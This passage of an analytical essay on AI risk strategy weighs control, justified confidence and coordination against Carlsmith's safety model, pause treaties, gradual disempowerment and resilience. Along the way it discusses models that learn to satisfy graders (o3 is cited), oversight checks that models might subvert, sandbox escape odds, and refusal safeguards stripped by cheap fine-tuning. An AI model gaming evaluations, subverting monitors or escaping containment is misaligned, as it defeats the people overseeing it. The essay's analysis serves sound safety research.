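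Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for caution. They also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would be accepting inspections from a country that was trying to hold it back. And they give China more reason to make its own chips, which American sales records would not cover. In September the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

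Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to find the weaknesses first. If only careful developers slow down, attackers may end up with better tools. But he says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and the argument depends on the defensive AI being aligned. An agreement could allow for defence by letting approved defenders use the best existing models while developers hold off on training stronger ones. Inspectors would then have to monitor how those defenders used the models, because a model that can find weaknesses to fix can also exploit them.

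## How one requirement can be met while another fails

An agreement to slow AI development can work as its signatories intended, but it will leave the world no safer if researchers make no progress in the extra time or if nobody can recognise a safe system. Similarly, a breakthrough in alignment does little good if only one company uses it. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a simple model of how safety work, evaluation and restraint fit together.

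### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

The model ranks AI systems by power on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

Suppose a developer's best system has a power of 60 and its safety range ends at 70. It can safely build a system at 65 but not one at 80. Whether it stays below 70 depends on what Carlsmith calls three security factors:

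- Safety progress extends the range, and makes it cheaper to build a system of a given power safely.
- Risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the end of the range are, and forecasts where the next system will fall.
- Capability restraint stops or redirects development before it leaves the range.

Poor evaluation can cause either kind of mistake. If evaluators can say only that the range ends between 62 and 82, a cautious developer will stop at 62 and give up eight points of safe progress. A developer that trusts the midpoint will build a system at 72, which is unsafe.

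Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak torch for finding it (risk evaluation) and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). They can also walk around a patch, which for AI might mean building narrow tools instead of general agents.

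His factors roughly match the three requirements Krueger listed in *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, but each is broader. A safety range can grow gradually, whereas "knowing how to build safe systems" sounds all-or-nothing. A method that works for this year's models may also fail on next year's. Safety progress also includes protecting the rest of the world. If banks and power companies fixed the flaws in their software, a developer's safety range could grow without any change to its models.

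Risk evaluation can succeed without producing justified confidence that a system is safe, because a good evaluation may show that the system is dangerous. Evaluation also has to be predictive, since a developer needs to know whether a system will be safe before building it.

Capability restraint includes a single company's decision to wait, as well as boycotts and shortages of chips or money. Krueger's third requirement is stricter because someone must prevent unsafe development everywhere. A company that stops on its own shows restraint, but its rivals may carry on.

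Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Safety is a matter of degree, and a system can be powerful in one area and weak in another. A developer that could build a system safely may choose a cheaper, unsafe way instead. No one can choose how hard the problem is, either. If alignment turns out to be easy, the safety range may already extend beyond anything developers will build soon, in which case even a careless civilisation would survive.

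### Eight combinations

The table below assumes that alignment is hard enough for a careless civilisation to fail at it. It treats each requirement as either met or unmet. "Confidence" here means the people deciding are sure enough to go ahead.

| Control | Confidence | Coordination | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe systems go ahead and unsafe ones do not |
| Yes | Yes | No | Careful developers are safe, but a careless one can still cause a catastrophe |
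| Yes | No | Yes | Safe systems go unused, or the authorities approve them on a guess |
| Yes | No | No | Developers gamble, and those with a sound method get lucky |
| No | Mistaken | Yes | The authorities approve an unsafe system, and everyone may adopt it |
| No | Mistaken | No | Developers race to release systems they wrongly think are safe |
| No | No | Yes | Development halts, with no sound way to restart it |
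| No | No | No | Developers race to release systems they know may be unsafe |

Krueger's wording would rule out confidence without control, since nobody can know that they know how to do something they can't do. But people can have impressive evidence for a false conclusion, so the table lists this case as mistaken confidence.

Mistaken confidence makes the outcome worse because it removes a reason for caution, as when a cracked bridge is certified as safe. A project that makes developers more confident in their systems can therefore increase the danger unless it also makes their judgments more accurate.

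### Safe systems that nobody can vouch for

Suppose a developer has a method that produces safe systems but cannot show that it works. A prudent regulator would refuse permission to use it. People would stay in control of AI but lose its main benefits, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure". He also warns that people who insist on "provably safe" systems may neglect ordinary methods that would make AI safer sooner.

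Without a regulator, the developer might release the system anyway, and no catastrophe would follow. But people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this, because a developer with an unsound method can have the same record as one with a sound method. If the unsound method gives each release a 10% chance of catastrophe, the developer using it still has a 35% chance of making ten releases in a row without one. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would survive to study the other 65% of cases.

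Some safety researchers deliberately accept part of this gamble. In a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Sam Bowman described an approach called Bumpers, in which developers use several checks, any of which might reveal that a model is misaligned and needs correcting. He acknowledged that the approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He expected that about six checks could be enough to stop any model of the relevant capability from subverting them all at once, but said this was not guaranteed.

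Bowman called this the best available option if AI kept advancing as quickly as he expected. With more time, developers could ask for better evidence, so the case for accepting weak confidence depends partly on a failure of coordination.

### Passing by trying again

Bowman also warned that trial and error can spoil the tests that developers depend on. Suppose a developer has no working method for making models safe, so every model it trains is dangerous, and its test catches 90% of dangerous models. Whenever a model fails, the developer trains and tests another. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that a dangerous model passes within the first ten attempts and a 90% chance that one does within the first 22.

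A reviewer who saw only that result would be misled, because the 21 earlier failures are good reason to think that the method doesn't work. The problem may be worse than calculated, because developers change whatever seems to have caused the failure rather than retraining at random. This may teach the model to pass the test without making it safe.

False assurance also leads people to drop other precautions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of escaping if it has internet access and a 2% chance if it stays in a sandbox. A developer unsure about the model will keep it in the sandbox. If the developer trusts a misleading test and gives the model internet access, the risk rises tenfold, although the model hasn't changed.

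A promise to stop developing a dangerous model gives little protection if evaluators miss the danger. In its safety framework, Meta says it will stop development if a model is "assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and the company cannot reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers this a clear commitment but calls for more detail on how Meta would contain such a model and when it would withdraw one already in use. But the commitment depends on Meta's assessment, so the company could keep its promise and still continue developing a dangerous model if its evaluators failed to recognize the risk.

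### One careful laboratory among five

Now suppose that one laboratory has solved the control problem and has excellent evidence that it has done so, but it can't influence anyone else. Five developers start out with a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe, and these risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%. One developer then adopts a method that cuts its own risk to 1%. The total risk becomes

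1 − 0.99 × 0.9^4 = 35%

| Developers using the method | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% |
| 1 | 35.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

The careful laboratory has cut its own risk by nine tenths but the world's by only about a seventh. Improving the method further would hardly help, since the total would still be 34% even if the laboratory's risk fell to zero. A much weaker method could do more good if all five developers used it. Halving each developer's risk to 5% would bring the total down to 23%. Persuading two of the five to stop altogether, with the other three still at 10%, would bring it down to 27%.

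The benefit of each adoption also grows as more developers join. The first developer to adopt the method lowers the total risk by 5.9 percentage points and the last lowers it by 8.6, because preventing a catastrophe at one developer achieves more when the others are unlikely to cause one.

These figures hold only if the five developers' systems fail independently. If the systems shared a flaw that made all five fail together or not at all, the total risk would start at 10% and stay there after one developer fixed its own system. It would fall to 1% only when all five had fixed theirs.

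If the careful laboratory's safer product won customers, the other four might cut corners to compete. If that raised each one's risk from 10% to 12%, the total would be back at 41%. Outside support for such a laboratory can have a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that subsidises AI developers, and finds that helping a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so.

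Good information wouldn't remove the competition either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides what keeps firms from holding back into three parts: they value early profits more than later ones, much of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and they compete for a prize. A developer that knew the exact risk of its next system would still face all three.

There may also be many more than five developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most will never have the chips to build anything dangerous, but the number that can will grow if algorithms keep improving. If each of the 72 had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 52%.

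Events in the autumn of 2026 followed this pattern. Under the White House accord, six American companies promised to check their own systems. Basu summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). Even if all six companies kept their promises, the accord would not restrain anyone else.

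### A halt that nobody knows how to end

If the five developers could coordinate but had neither control nor justified confidence, they would all stop. This is probably the safest position for a civilisation that doesn't know how to build safe AI, but it isn't completely safe and would be hard to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause explains why a halt may leave some danger. It is close to a mathematical version of Carlsmith's. If A is the capability frontier and X is the level that safety research can handle, the distance between them is

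D = A − X

There is no risk when D is zero or less. When D is positive, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A pause stops A from growing but doesn't reduce it, so the risk lasts until X catches up. Suppose the frontier is six months of full-speed development ahead of safety research, which advances half as fast. Safety research then needs a year of pause to catch up. If the risk of disaster stays at 1% a month for as long as there is a gap, the total risk over that year is about 11%. The total is lower if the monthly risk falls as the gap narrows. If safety research also stops, the gap never closes, and the total risk reaches 45% after five years.

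Developers could reduce the danger by switching off their most powerful models, unless other people already had copies. They could also continue safety research. A ban on all work with advanced AI would be simple to explain, but it might prevent the experiments that researchers need to make AI safe.

In his 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping unsafe work) from "green-lighting" (approving safe work). An inspector can decide to stop a training run just by counting chips. To approve one, the inspector needs good evidence that the resulting system will be safe, and may have to study the developer's most valuable secrets to get that evidence.

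A national regulator could read AI companies' safety cases fairly easily, just as aviation authorities inspect confidential aircraft designs without building aircraft or passing the designs to competitors. Rival companies would not have to merge or share their methods with each other. The regulator would not control the AI systems it approved, so the arrangement would also concentrate less power.

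Approval is much harder between hostile states. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, it would probably assume that its algorithms would soon reach Beijing. Each submission might then help a secret programme catch up, which would shorten how long the halt could safely last. The country in the lead would have the most to lose from taking part.

Carlsmith considers several solutions, none of them easy. Countries could share their secrets freely, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could look for more neutral evaluators. They could also have an AI examine the secrets and report only whether the system had passed, but both countries would then need justified confidence in that AI. Or they could simply agree to stop and leave approval for later.

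Leaving the conditions for ending an agreement until later would be normal in international law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a state can leave before then. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan had given the required two years' notice, while the danger of a naval arms race was growing.

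Finke looked for conditions that would make it safe to relax an AI treaty and found that the easiest to verify tend to be the least accurate indicators of safety. Everyone can agree on when five years have passed, but the passage of time is not evidence that AI has become safe. A lack of accidents is weak evidence, because the treaty would have kept the most dangerous systems from existing. An opponent of AI might cause accidents to keep the treaty in force. Expert agreement that alignment methods work would be more relevant, but governments would have to agree on who the experts were and what to ask them.

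Passing a test can be a weaker condition for restarting work than it appears. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output, but none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that allowed work to restart after 3,000 hours of testing without a complete success would have allowed it too soon.

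He recommends a five-year treaty under which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This would give the research a deadline and some staff, which is better than leaving everything for later. But the deadline might arrive before anyone knew how to make AI safe, and governments would then have to choose between another delay and an unsafe restart.

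Such a halt could also go wrong by never ending. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society will ban AI development with no end in practice, even if supporters want only a short pause. Officials have an incentive to keep a ban because people will blame them for a catastrophe that follows its removal, but may never notice the benefits they miss while it stays in place.

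The halt could also collapse. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped, and someone with a hundredth would need about four and a half. If AI research assistants cut the halving time to four months, someone with a tenth would need just over one year. A halt might slow this progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments.

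Karnofsky's *We're not ready* warned that a partial pause could end in a rush to use accumulated progress, either because of a loophole or because people felt that its supporters had "cried wolf". Carlsmith would therefore prefer a series of standards to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a standard before each new level of capability, and the restraint would continue after they had met it.

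### How each requirement affects the others

A cheap safety method makes restraint easier, because developers lose less by using it. Fudenberg and Koh give exact conditions for this. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. In the simplest version of the model, being ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, λ. Restraint can last only if

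λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

and racing can last only if

λ ≤ (1 − g) × α

Suppose α is 40% a year and β is 20%. If safety research moves at half the top speed, firms will hold back only if the risk is at least about 10% a year, and they may still race until it passes about 20%. If safety research moves at nine tenths of the top speed, these thresholds fall to 2% and 4%, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up only a tenth of its top speed and a much smaller danger is enough to make it hold back.

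Faster work on alignment can also bring danger closer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of it speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities, even though the researchers mean well. A model that follows instructions reliably is more useful, so it attracts more customers and investment, and it can help with the next round of AI research. In Carlsmith's terms, alignment work may push out the capability frontier as well as the safety range, and its effect on risk depends on which moves further. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that the effect of cheaper computing power similarly depends on whether safety or performance improves faster when developers have more of it.

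Shared evidence makes agreement easier, because a government that sees no danger has little reason to accept limits. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which might otherwise have seemed too costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks worry them and which safety methods look promising. He expects many contradictions in their answers today, but there might also be unexpected agreement.

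Coordination can improve the evidence. Developers can compare their results if they agree on common tests, and they can finish studying a system before it is obsolete if they agree to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race instead draws time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

How long restraint has to last depends on how the alignment research is done. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the work. An agreement would then have to allow enough chips and capable enough models for that work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use a halt to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that improving biological brains and then waiting for the improved humans to solve alignment would take more than a decade. He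 thinks an agreement based mainly on chips could prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, so a plan that needs a decade would probably require a much stronger agreement.

### How one failure can hide another

A successful halt can hide the fact that nobody knows how to control advanced AI. If serious accidents stop after governments ban more powerful systems, voters may conclude that AI has become safe, even though the accident record covers only the weaker systems that the ban allows. The halt's success may therefore make it harder to persuade people that it is still necessary.

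Bad tests can make it impossible to tell whether developers would keep their promises to stop. If every model passes, no developer has to choose between its promise and its profits. Bad tests can also go unnoticed when competition would lead a company to release a model whatever the results, because the company then has little reason to check whether its tests detect danger. It may not learn that they don't until it has finally agreed to rely on them.

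Evaluators can uncover some of these failures before a real emergency. Researchers can check a test by training some models to misbehave in secret and seeing how many of them the test catches. A regulator could check restraint by ordering every developer, without warning, to stop training for one day. Any company that missed the deadline or argued about the order would reveal a weakness while the delay was still harmless. But a company loses little by stopping for one day, so one that obeyed might still refuse to stop for a year.

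## Whether the three requirements are distinct and sufficient

Krueger wrote in 2019 that reducing the risk of extinction requires progress on control, justified confidence and global coordination. He did not say that progress on all three would be enough, so a fourth requirement would not refute him. But the list would need revising if two of its entries were the same problem, or if people could stay safe without solving one of them.

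### When knowing how depends on checking

Control and confidence are the hardest of the three requirements to distinguish. Carlsmith's model also separates them, but he concedes that making AI systems safe and knowing when they are safe depend closely on each other. Suppose a laboratory has ten methods for training a superintelligent AI. Exactly one produces a safe system, and nobody can tell which. It would be odd to say that this laboratory knows how to build safe AI, since picking a method at random gives it a 10% chance of success.

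Now suppose the laboratory has a test that the good method always passes and each bad method has a 20% chance of passing. If the staff pick at random from the methods that pass, their chance of success rises to about 45%. If each bad method has only a 1% chance of passing, their chance of success rises to about 96%. These gains come without any new method for making AI safe, so the laboratory mostly lacked a way to check the methods it already had.

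The Royal Navy's cure for scurvy shows how a method that works for reasons nobody understands can fail unnoticed. From 1795 the Navy issued lemon juice to its sailors, and the disease almost disappeared from the fleet. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors ate fresh food more often. Then scurvy struck the British Arctic Expedition of 1875, which had taken lime juice with it. The Navy knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy but not why, so it didn't realize that lime juice was a poor substitute. AI developers change their models often, and a safety method they don't understand could stop working in the same way.

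Still, a test can show that a system is unsafe without showing how to make it safe. A laboratory with ten bad methods and a perfect test would know not to go ahead, but more testing would not give it a safe system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a similar relationship between three abilities that people need when they hand work to AI: comprehension (understanding how a system works and what it will do), instruction (telling it what to do) and control (keeping or regaining command when the other two fail). They expect research on comprehension to help with the others without replacing them. An off switch, for example, can work even if nobody understands the machine it stops.

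ARCHES also sorts the ways someone might deploy an AI that humanity could neither stop nor survive. An investigator would ask the questions below in order and stop at the first "yes". The last column adds the closest entry on Krueger's list.

| Question | Name for the failure | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI emerge without any one team being mainly responsible? | Uncoordinated development | Coordination |
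| Did the team fail to see that the AI would be unstoppable? | Unrecognised prepotence | Confidence |
| Did the team fail to see that people could not survive it? | Unrecognised misalignment | Confidence |
| Did the AI get out against the team's wishes? | Involuntary deployment | Control |
| None of these | Voluntary deployment | Coordination |

A team that doesn't know how to make its AI safe, and realises this, causes no disaster unless the AI gets out or the team releases it anyway. In most rows, a failure of control has to combine with a failure of confidence or coordination before anybody dies, which is a good reason to treat the three requirements as distinct. However, they don't match the failures exactly. An AI can get out because it escapes or because hackers steal it, and protection against theft has no clear place on Krueger's list.

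### Who has to know

The phrase "knowing that we know" doesn't specify who "we" are. On Carlsmith's scale of power, a company might be able to safely build a system rated 80 if every employee followed the best practice known anywhere, but only a system rated 65 with its actual staff and deadlines. Another company's limit might be 40. Carlsmith's model also doesn't specify who estimates these limits, or how the estimates reach someone with the authority to stop development.

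Carlsmith deliberately left such details out to keep his model simple enough to use. That is reasonable for a tool for thinking, but the model is less helpful to a government writing rules, which has to name the evaluator and decide what happens when a company ignores the evaluator's findings. His other two factors, safety progress and capability restraint, are also hard to separate, because alignment work can advance the capability frontier as well as expand the safety range.

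### What obedient AI leaves unsolved

Suppose developers have solved the control problem and can prove it. In his 2023 talk, Krueger asked what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. He didn't know, but thought current norms and governance would not cope, because many people would start exploiting flaws they aren't clever enough to exploit today. He then imagined that only Sam Altman woke up smarter, by a factor of a million. AI that obeys its users might produce something like the anarchy of the first scenario, while AI that obeys its developer would concentrate power as a vastly smarter Altman might. Krueger added that people might adapt their norms if the change came smoothly enough.

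Critch and Krueger had used a related example in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. One of these people could fit 500 years of thought into the six months that a quick legislature might need to close a loophole. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

They also argue that a world with one powerful AI serving one person or institution would not last. Outsiders would demand a share of control. Its creators might disagree about how to use it and would have reason to sell copies, and rivals would have reason to imitate it. Many people would then depend on many AI systems, which could interact badly even if each did what its owner wanted. Competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010, when, Nielsen notes, markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.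 Testing systems one at a time would not find such problems. A thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, and some failures might appear only when three or more systems interact.

An optimist can reply that people will work out how to share powerful AI once they have it. Critch and Krueger's example of past success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. That was fast for a treaty, but 14 years is longer than the time since Krueger began making his list. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether people will do as well with AI, but they recommend preparing in advance.

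One of their scenarios is an especially difficult case for a rule against building unsafe systems. Group A runs a powerful AI that develops machine learning software but lacks one key ability. When Group B publishes an algorithm, Group A's system finds it, gains the missing ability and becomes unstoppable, even though each group might have had an honest and convincing safety case for its own work.

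Krueger could keep his list unchanged by using the word "system" more broadly. ARCHES defines an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which could include all the AI in an economy. But a system that large has no developer who could write a safety case for it, and no inspector could shut it down by giving an order to one company.

A more common way to defend the three requirements as sufficient is to make the control requirement more demanding. If "safe" AI meant AI that acted for the good of humanity, it would refuse to help a dictator and would share out the wealth it produced. But most developers aim only for AI that does what its developers or users intend, and an AI that obeyed a dictator would meet that standard. Publishing a model for everyone to use would not necessarily spread the power either, since whoever owned the most chips could run the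 most copies.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI disobeying them. ARCHES describes an economy in which companies run entirely by AI outcompete those run by people, first in fields such as finance and manufacturing, and eventually in mining and forestry. Once these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, they would have no reason to trade with humans. Their waste or use of resources might then make the Earth uninhabitable for people, who can tolerate a much narrower range of temperatures, air quality and water quality than machines can.

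Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, extended this argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long, and strikes give workers leverage because trains and hospitals stop. If AI did the work, strikes would no longer cause disruption. Elections and consumer choice would still exist, but might lose their force as AI produced most of the wealth and much of the culture. These changes could reinforce each other, since wealth buys political influence and politics shapes who gets the wealth. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over society, and classifies this as an existential catastrophe.

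People could hand most decisions to AI without any single year's change looking dangerous. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human decisions each year, people would be making less than 10% of the original decisions after 22 years. A company that refused to hand over decisions would lose business to those that did.

Pensioners do little paid work but still have great influence in most democracies because they vote. This shows that people without economic leverage can keep political power, at least while the institutions that protect it hold. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and their votes count because governments still need the consent of the people who staff them. We don't yet know whether voting would protect a population whose work nobody needed.

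The risk from AI running much of the economy is probably the clearest gap in the 2019 list. It could remain even if every system were under control, with excellent evidence of that, and every developer kept to an agreement never to build an unsafe one. An agreement that also limited how much of the economy AI could run might help, but that is a different agreement from one that prevents a takeover.

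### Danger from the power itself

Krueger set misuse aside, but Nielsen thinks separating it from loss of control hides what the two have in common. In his view, the fundamental danger is the destructive power that superintelligent AI would confer, whether people or machines used it.

His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Aum Shinrikyo was a real doomsday cult in Japan whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people.

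Developers can train AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects refusals to fail eventually. Armies and open-source groups will disagree with companies about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and safeguards are cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

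Suppose that one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would end civilisation if they could. If AI gives each of them an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.7% a year. If it gives each of them a 1% chance, somebody almost certainly succeeds. These figures would be the same even if everyone else had perfect control over their AI systems.

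Global coordination could cover this danger if "unsafe" AI included any AI that would help a mass murderer. But coordination would then have to keep such AI from everyone who might misuse it, for as long as the danger lasted, which would be much harder than limiting a handful of leading developers for a few years.

Nielsen accepts that aligned AI is useful. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps until training for it gets in the way of swimming. When asked what people should do instead, he answered, "I wish I knew." He favours work that strengthens governance and defences outside the AI companies, and doubts that institutions will adapt quickly enough on their own.

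### Putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the framing that Nielsen and Krueger share. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable. In their account, catastrophe might follow if growing capability gives AI more power and that power leads to a loss of control. They would rather use audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs to stop capable AI from gaining dangerous power than try to make powerful AI behave well, as alignment research does.

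They also argue that the main defences should lie outside the AI model. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but a spam filter may catch the fraud whoever wrote it. They think the same defences would protect against misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. For example, astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

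Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary business caution to prevent much of the harm. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owner would then switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. This argument is good for clumsy systems but weaker for a system that behaves well because it has worked out what its graders want, as the later versions of o3 seemed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

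They also assume that companies hand over consequential work to AI systems gradually, as the systems prove reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. It warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of checks.

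Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would fail because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, and want policymakers to build it before the harm occurs. Many of their measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. But they admit that others, including the release of open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

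*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, changes the presentation of the view more than its substance. It says the original essay should have stressed the value of resilience against gradual and diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, which brings the view a little closer to the concerns of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also says that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, since some readers took "normal" to mean that adapting would be easy.

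In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but thought that the risks from AI justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent that it does, because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Proposals to track AI chips depend on chips being such a bottleneck. Chips do limit who can train the most advanced models, but they have not stopped others from catching up. The 2026 Singapore document estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability measured.

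Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that restricting access might help in the short run, and that AI-assisted hackers pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. They also acknowledged that governments have so far done little to build resilience. Building it requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is a serious problem for their strategy, and it resembles the problem with global coordination, since both depend on governments doing what they have mostly failed to do.

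Resilience and restrictions can also support each other. In the example of 800 would-be destroyers, keeping AI away from nine tenths of them would cut the yearly risk from 7.7% to 0.8%. Defences that made each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed would do the same, and the two together would cut the risk to 0.08%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly defends nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives policymakers time to strengthen society. Some defences work against both people and machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) suggests monitoring genetic engineering equipment, which a terrorist and a rogue AI might both need to make a pathogen.

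The case for adding resilience as a fourth requirement is therefore strong. Carlsmith's version already allows for it under safety progress, but Krueger's wording covers only the AI systems and the people who build them. Resilience is much less convincing as a replacement for the original three, because a society can patch its software and screen orders for synthetic DNA but may not be able to prepare for every plan a superintelligent opponent could devise.

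### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It also divides AI safety research into three areas, but they don't match Krueger's.

| Krueger's requirement | Where the 2025 document deals with it |
|---|---|
| Control problem | "Development", which covers designing a system to behave as intended, and "control", which covers monitoring it afterwards and stepping in |
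| Justified confidence | "Risk assessment", and the part of "development" that checks whether a system meets its specification |
| Global coordination | No area of its own, though "control" includes tracking chips and hardware that could verify international agreements |

The document deliberately excludes policy research and describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. Limiting the scope to technical research also made agreement easier. Rival countries can both support better ways to test AI without settling which of them would have to stop building it, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. But the three areas are not a complete plan, because they cover methods for making AI safe and measuring its risks but no way to make a reluctant company use them.

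In 2025, research on resilience was a short part of the "control" area. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made it a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that preventing harm was not enough. The document still excludes policy research, but it acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.
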